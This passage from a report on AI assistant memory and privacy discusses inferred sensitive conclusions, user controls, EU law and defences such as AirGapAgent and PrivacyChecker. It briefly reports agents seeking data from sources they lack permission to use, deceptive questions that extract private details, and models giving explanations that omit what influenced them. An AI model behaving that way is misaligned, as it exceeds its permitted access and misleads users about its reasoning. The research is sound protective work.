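Several products already offer a version of this control. ChatGPT can list sources under an answer, and users can sometimes mark one as irrelevant. Claude links to the old chats it refers to. According to Woodward, Gemini is meant to explain what it used from connected apps, and users can ask for more information if it doesn't.

The system can produce such a list from just a log of the entries it retrieved. The log shows which entries the model received, but not which of them changed the answer. To measure an entry's influence, the system would have to generate the answer again without it and compare the two versions. Testing ten entries this way would take ten extra runs, and the results could still mislead. If any two of the three pregnancy entries are enough to make the model suggest seeing a pharmacist, removing one changes nothing, so each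 would appear to have had no effect. Testing every combination of ten entries would take more than a thousand runs.

Asking the model to explain its answer is easier but less reliable. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can produce plausible explanations that omit what influenced their answers. Gemini's option to regenerate an answer without personalisation is a rough but useful alternative because users can see whether the advice changes.

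Even an imperfect list would help, because a user who saw all three entries under a packing list might notice that the model had read them together. In Taheri and colleagues' study, all five participants who discussed making stored information visible liked the idea, and one said it might make them willing to use the assistant more.

### Asking before using a sensitive conclusion

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an assistant treat its significant inferences as hypotheses and ask the user to confirm them. Taheri and colleagues similarly want users to be able to confirm, correct or discard an inference that they have a disability.

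The system would have to put the conclusion into words before answering, judge how sensitive and how likely it is, then ask the person about it and wait for a reply. This needs a separate check because the model ordinarily draws the conclusion and writes the answer together. It also needs a threshold for when to ask, since conclusions that are 27% likely would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

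Asking a user to confirm a conclusion can itself do harm. "Are you pregnant?" might appear on a screen that a colleague can see, or reach someone who has recently miscarried. If the user says yes, a guess becomes a stated fact, and the system may store it. An assistant can often get the information it needs for its advice without revealing a suspicion by asking the general questions a pharmacist would ask anyone. Frequent questions also tire people, so it makes sense to ask only when the conclusion would affect something important, such as medical advice or a message to someone else.

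### Barring a topic

One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted to be able to tell the model to "shut up" about certain subjects. A participant in Taheri and colleagues' study wanted to stop an assistant's repeated warnings about disability benefits but keep the rest of its memory.

A ban is easiest to enforce on what the system stores, because a filter can check each new line of a summary and reject one such as "may be pregnant". Enforcing it on answers is much harder, because the model still receives the clues. The InferPriv test showed that a reply can reveal a condition without naming it. A company would therefore have to test whether the clues change even those answers that never mention the subject, and it still could not promise that it had removed all of their influence.

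The ban can also reveal the secret. A "never infer pregnancy" setting is a stronger clue than a dislike of soft cheese, and it would be stored in the same account. A default ban on all health conclusions for every user reveals nothing about any one of them. Google has roughly this default for Gemini, which is meant to avoid making assumptions about users' health. But an assistant that strictly followed such a rule would not suggest the pharmacist unless it gave everyone the same advice.

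### Separate profiles

Users can also keep different parts of their lives in separate memories, and some do this by hand. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants used separate accounts for business, personal matters and a hobby, because they found untangling mixed memories harder than explaining something twice. Another participant thought controls over what information sessions share would be overwhelming.

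Separation works only if every entry is labeled with its profile and retrieval, chat search and summaries all follow those labels. If the user kept cooking in one profile and health and travel in another, the first would hold two of the three entries, which support a probability of 27%. The second would hold only the appointment, which supports 6%. But the user has to start every chat in the right profile, and one question about food safety in the health profile could bring two of the clues together again. The company also still holds both profiles under one account.

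Of these controls, only separate profiles reliably stop the assistant from reading certain entries together, at least while the user keeps the profiles separate. The others mainly help people discover or limit what happens afterwards.

### Taking the memory elsewhere

A user who dislikes how one assistant handles these matters can switch to another, but unless they can take the memory with them, they will have to explain everything again. That discourages them from leaving. The companies best placed to build such records also gain the most from keeping the records where they are. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that switching will become harder if a few model companies hold people's accumulated context.

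The GDPR gives people a right to move their data between services in some circumstances. According to guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, this right covers what a person provided, including data recorded while they used the service, but not what the company inferred. The export methods that AI companies recommend go further. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for users to paste into their old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and "any context you've learned about me from past conversations", with nothing summarised or omitted.

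An export could be one of the better ways to find out what an assistant would conclude about its user, because the model has to go through the record and write down what it has learned. But the model may leave things out or add guesses. When the user pastes the export into Claude, Claude extracts what it considers important and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic describes this import feature as experimental.

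Gemini can import much more. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, in up to five files a day of up to 5 GB each. In April 2026, Google said it used imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. It did not offer the import feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

Moving in this way leaves the original record in place, so two companies hold all three pregnancy entries until the user deletes the old memories and chats. The companies have different retention periods and different exposure to hackers and warrants. Anthropic notes that users can change its prompt to exclude sensitive information, but few people would think to exclude a recipe preference.

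The Stanford workshop favoured a more selective approach, in which users would control one store of memories and give each service only what it needs for a particular purpose. In the report's example, a family moves to another state and lets the new clinic see a child's vaccination record but nothing else. The store would also separate facts the user declared from inferences a model made, and record the source and degree of confidence for each. A recipe service could then receive the food preference without the hospital appointment or the inference "may be pregnant".

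This would require competing companies to agree on a common format and rules for access, and according to the report, current memory products do not work together. A single store would also be a more valuable target than any of the separate ones. For now, users who switch assistants can do some of the selecting by hand, cutting the exported text down to what the new assistant needs before pasting it in. They can then delete the old copy.

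## When should an assistant combine memories, and how can combining be limited?

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that penicillin once gave them a rash. In October a dentist prescribes amoxicillin for an infected tooth, and the user asks whether to take it with food. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, but many people don't know that, so the user may not think to mention the rash again. The assistant can warn them if it reads the old entry alongside the new question, but otherwise it will answer only the question about food.

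Like the pregnancy guess, the warning is an inference that depends on combining records from different sessions, so a rule against all combining would block both. The best argument for combining is that people don't always know enough to pick out the relevant facts themselves. Telling users to repeat whatever matters doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the rash is relevant.

Reading more of the record can also prevent a wrong guess. The entries about alcohol, food and hospital visits suggest a pregnancy, but a fourth entry recording an immune-suppressing infusion would explain all three.

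These arguments support reading entries together when a question requires it, but not writing "may be pregnant" into a profile summary in case it proves useful. The stored guess could affect unrelated chats or be disclosed to someone with a warrant.

### Four uses of a conclusion

An assistant can act on a conclusion without mentioning it, as when it leaves unpasteurised cheese out of a week's menus. The user's request justifies this if the facts bear on the task and the answer would still be reasonable if the conclusion were wrong. Menus without unpasteurised cheese suit someone who is pregnant, someone taking immune-suppressing drugs and someone who just dislikes it. Silent use is harder to defend when a wrong guess would change the substance of the advice, as in the slanted answers about pensions described earlier, because users can't correct a guess they never see.

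Staying silent about amoxicillin would be a mistake, because the user has a decision to make and lacks a fact they need. The assistant can tell them that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that they once mentioned a rash, and leave the conclusion to them and their dentist. Saying "You may be pregnant" is harder to justify, because the user may well know already, and a general question about health and other medicines would protect them just as well.

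An assistant needs the user's authority, as well as a good reason, to share such information with someone else. It should mention the rash if the user asks it to write to the dentist about the prescription, but not if they ask it to write to their manager about a morning off. If a draft contains a conclusion that the user has never stated, the assistant should probably point it out, because people skim drafts. Emergencies are the most likely exception to needing the user's authority, since a paramedic treating an unconscious user would want to know about the penicillin.

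Finally, the assistant could act on the conclusion, for instance by cancelling the prescription. When doctors test people who report a penicillin allergy, they find that most can take it safely, so cancelling the order could deprive the user of the best treatment. With the invented odds used earlier, an assistant that acted on the pregnancy guess would be wrong nearly one time in three. Acting without asking seems defensible only if the user has authorised that kind of action and can easily reverse it. Some actions also reveal information to other people. If an assistant changes the user's wine to juice in a booking for a team dinner, the colleague who organised it may also guess that the user is pregnant.

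### When someone else may be reading

When an assistant tells the user a conclusion, other people may learn it too. A family may share one account on a kitchen tablet, a colleague may be watching a shared screen, and a smart speaker reads its answers aloud to the whole room. If the assistant doesn't know who is there, it can give advice that suits anyone. For example, it can say that people who have ever reacted to penicillin should check before taking amoxicillin. This protects the user nearly as well as a personal warning and reveals nothing from the record.

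In a group chat, the assistant at least has a list of members. The memory system by Liu described earlier uses such lists to keep an item from anyone who wasn't present when the system recorded it. If the user mentioned a food allergy in a chat with both parents, the assistant can use that fact later with either parent alone. But if the user mentioned it privately to one parent, the assistant can't use it when the other is present. When the system can't tell who is present, it allows only public information, and it did so in all 16 test scenarios that called for it.

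This rule sometimes makes the assistant withhold information that everyone in the chat already knows. If the user told each parent about a pregnancy in a separate chat, the assistant couldn't use that fact in a chat with both of them. Liu accepts this drawback because working out what several people each know independently would require further inferences from the content of their chats. The rule also relies on the messaging service to name the participants correctly. On the kitchen tablet, the service would name only the account's owner, even if someone else was reading.

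### European rules on combining data

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the company must consider several things:

- how closely the new purpose relates to the old one
- the setting in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
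- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

A company that collected a recipe request in order to suggest recipes could easily justify using it for a dinner menu. It would struggle to justify combining the request with a hospital appointment to choose adverts for prams, unless the user had consented.

Purpose limitation is weaker if the company can describe its original purpose as "personalisation", which arguably covers every later combination of memories. European regulators warned in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as a specific purpose. How much the principle restricts an assistant therefore depends largely on how precisely regulators make companies state what memory is for.

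A German competition case dealt with combining more directly. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop adding data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites to people's Facebook accounts without their voluntary consent. Each service could still collect its own data. The authority argued that Facebook had abused its dominant position by requiring people to accept the combination to use the network.

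A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order that August, but the Federal Court of Justice provisionally restored it in June 2020. Its judges objected that users couldn't choose between a service personalised with data from across the web and one based only on what they shared on Facebook. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may take breaches of the GDPR into account. It also held that people must be able to keep using a service if they refuse data processing it doesn't need, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. The case ended in October 2024, after Meta had given users more control over whether it combined their data.

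The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) turned the idea behind the German case into a general rule for "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates. Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to give users a specific choice and get their consent before combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services or from other companies' services. It needs the same consent to use personal data from a designated service in its separate services, or the reverse. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose at most once a year. It does not need consent to meet a legal duty, protect someone's life or carry out a public task, but the article has no exception for performing a contract or for the company's legitimate interests.

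Letting users refuse to have their data combined does little good if those who refuse get a bad product. According to the German consumer federation vzbv (2024), gatekeepers must offer an equivalent service to people who choose less personalisation, and must not use manipulative designs to influence the choice. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either accept the combination of their data for advertising or pay for a version without adverts.

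The Act can cover virtual assistants, but its duties apply only to services the Commission has designated, and the first list, in 2023, included no virtual assistants. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That law requires risk assessments and independent audits, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), but designation under it doesn't make Article 5(2) apply.

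Google's position is different because the 2023 list included Search and YouTube. Gemini's Personal Intelligence can draw on both, so in the EU Google would need consent for that combination even if Gemini were not on the list. The Commission decided in 2023 not to designate Gmail, so a link between Gmail and Gemini might fall outside the rule, though the GDPR would still apply.

Article 5(2) restricts joining separate services, so it does not cover the three pregnancy entries if the user typed them all into one assistant. People used to leave recipes, medical questions and travel plans with different companies, but a general assistant collects them in one place without its company having to join any services.

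### Dividing the store

Hannoon and colleagues compared three ways of sorting memories. In the first, a language model sorted each user's memories under eleven fixed headings, such as health, finance and schedule. In the second, the model could add its own headings, such as family. The third used a tree with subheadings, so that a diabetes diagnosis went under "conditions" and insulin under "medications".

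Flexible headings produced the 8.8-point average reduction in leakage mentioned earlier. Fixed headings reduced leakage by 5.7 points and the tree by 4.2. Neither kind of heading reduced usefulness much. Failures to use a needed memory rose from 23.3% to 24.4% with fixed headings but fell to 20.7% with flexible ones. But even with flexible headings, DeepSeek V3.2 still used memories inappropriately in 55% of cases, down from 69%.

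The method has little downside because the model still receives every memory. For the same reason, the headings discourage some connections but block none. The three pregnancy entries might appear under food, health and schedule, and the model could still read them together. Hannoon and colleagues found that the method worked worst when a memory belonged to more than one area, as a preference for cooked food arguably does. They also tested the model with no more than 16 memories at a time, far fewer than a long-term user would accumulate.

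Separate projects create a real barrier because the model never receives entries from other projects. But with ChatGPT's project-only memory, a user who had mentioned the rash in a health project and asked about amoxicillin elsewhere would get no warning. A designer could let a few facts, such as drug allergies, cross every boundary, but people often can't foresee which less obvious facts will matter. Liu objects to systems that divide memory by user or session because one person takes part in several groups. A label with the user's name doesn't show whether they said something privately or in front of colleagues.

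### Passing on only what the task needs

An assistant that deals with outsiders can also bring less of the user's data into the conversation. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's task and personal data before the outsider has said anything, and selects the details that the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and receives only those details, so a deceptive question cannot extract anything else from it, however persuasive the question is. If the outsider asks for more, the system can ask the user.

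The test used invented users and tasks such as booking a restaurant or answering a recruiter. The table gives the figure for an ordinary agent first and AirGapAgent second, on the easier part of the test, which covered six tasks.

| Model | Needed details shared | Private details protected, plain questions | Private details protected, deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 98.9% / 88.7% | 94.4% / 97.2% | 45.2% / 96.7% |
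| Gemini Pro | 74.1% / 65.5% | 95.7% / 97.6% | 37.6% / 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.6% / 78.9% | 93.8% / 97.0% | 31.4% / 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 87.1% / 83.2% | 88.9% / 95.7% | 34.8% / 90.9% |

Gemini Ultra gained about three points of privacy and lost ten points of usefulness when the outsider was honest, which many users would consider a bad trade. The privacy gain was far larger when the outsider was deceptive. These models are old now, and Gemini Ultra itself labelled what each task needed, though the researchers checked its labels. In one case, a user's holiday preferences were labelled appropriate for a job interview on the grounds that an employer might need them to plan shifts.

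The first model also needs a specific description of what the user wants. When it was given only the general area, such as health or scheduling, average protection on the full set of tasks fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) likewise identified unclear context as a crucial barrier to good decisions about sharing. People often give assistants vague requests, so asking one clarifying question before starting may protect privacy more than a stricter filter would.

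AirGapAgent limits combining only in the second model. The first has to read everything to decide what is relevant, just as an assistant has to read the entry about the rash to know that it bears on amoxicillin. The second can still draw conclusions from what it receives. In the deceptive test, the first model withheld the user's gender in 73% of the cases where it was private, but the second declined to state it in only 39% of them. The second model could probably guess the gender from details such as an email address.

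*Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to online forms. A supervising model described each field in terms of contextual integrity, including the recipient, the type of information and the purpose, and then decided whether the assistant should fill it in. With Gemini Ultra, this assistant filled in 87% of the necessary fields correctly and 1% of those it should have left blank. An assistant that was only told to censor itself filled in 79% and 21% respectively. With no privacy measures, the same model filled in 93.7% of all fields correctly.

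Supervision caused a much larger drop in completed fields with a smaller model. Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights leaked nothing under supervision but filled in only 68% of the necessary fields, compared with 90% when it censored itself and leaked everything. The right answers were not always clear either, since eight people who judged which details each kind of form needs left nearly a third of the combinations of form and detail unsettled.

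The assistant also considered each field separately, so it would miss what the answers to a clinic's questions about diet, alcohol and other appointments reveal together.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes similar judgements while an agent is working. It lists each information flow, decides whether to allow it and gives a reason. On the PrivacyLens test, it reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1% to 8.3%, and Microsoft reports that the agent could still do its tasks. It helped less in more complicated work. When OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, such as an email account, leakage fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

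A filter also has little effect if the agent can fetch the data another way. An assistant that leaves the hospital appointment out of its memory could still find it in a linked calendar. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, reports that an agent that lacks a detail may look for it in sources it has no permission to use. Telling the agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the resulting disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

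### Training the model to disregard a fact

Developers can also try to change the model itself. *It Takes Two* (2026) defines the ideal result as an equation:

P(answer | task, allowed facts, other facts) = P(answer | task, allowed facts)

Adding facts that don't suit the task should not change the probability of any possible answer. If the user wants a dinner menu, the hospital appointment should not affect any of the wording. This standard is much stricter than telling a model not to mention the appointment. A model that met it would not leave the faint traces that the InferPriv test found in replies about hotels and meals.

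No current method achieves this. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 invented examples, each with facts a message should include and facts it should leave out. They first had models reason about what to share before writing, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The score was the fraction of needed facts included minus the fraction of forbidden facts included, so a message with three of four needed facts and one of five forbidden ones would score 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55.

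The table gives PrivacyLens results for the original model, the model with the reasoning prompt and the trained model, in that order. The helpfulness scale runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leakage | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% / 28.8% / 31.1% | 1.78 / 1.17 / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% / 44.8% / 33.7% | 1.99 / 2.13 / 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% / 21.3% / 18.5% | 1.05 / 1.29 / 1.18 |
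| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% / 42.8% / 33.9% | 2.37 / 2.27 / 2.30 |

The reasoning prompt made Mistral much less helpful, and training restored its helpfulness. Training left Llama's overall leakage almost unchanged, but Llama was unhelpful to begin with and so had less opportunity to leak. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that covers the same work, reports that leakage among Llama's helpful answers fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. After training, every model still leaked in roughly a fifth to a third of cases. The dissertation also acknowledges that a keyword-based score is crude.

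*It Takes Two* first tried training a model directly towards its equation. The resulting model leaked less but left out much more of what the task needed. The paper then used two copies of the model as teachers. One received reasons for including each needed fact, the other received reasons for leaving out each forbidden one, and the model learned from both. On the CIMemories profiles, a small Qwen model originally revealed about 26% of attributes inappropriately after 48 tasks. Lan's method reduced this to about 21%, and the two teachers reduced it to below 5%.

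The training had mixed effects on usefulness, although the researchers write that these gains don't reduce it. On a separate set of test messages, four of the seven models included less of what the task needed after training, with losses of about two to ten percentage points. Two improved considerably and one stayed about the same. All were small models with four to eight billion weights.

Both methods also depend on labels for individual facts. An assistant booking dinner may properly mention alcohol-free drinks, fully cooked food and a date that avoids a hospital appointment. If the labels allowed all three, training would reward a message that included them, even if the restaurant could tell from the message that the user was pregnant.
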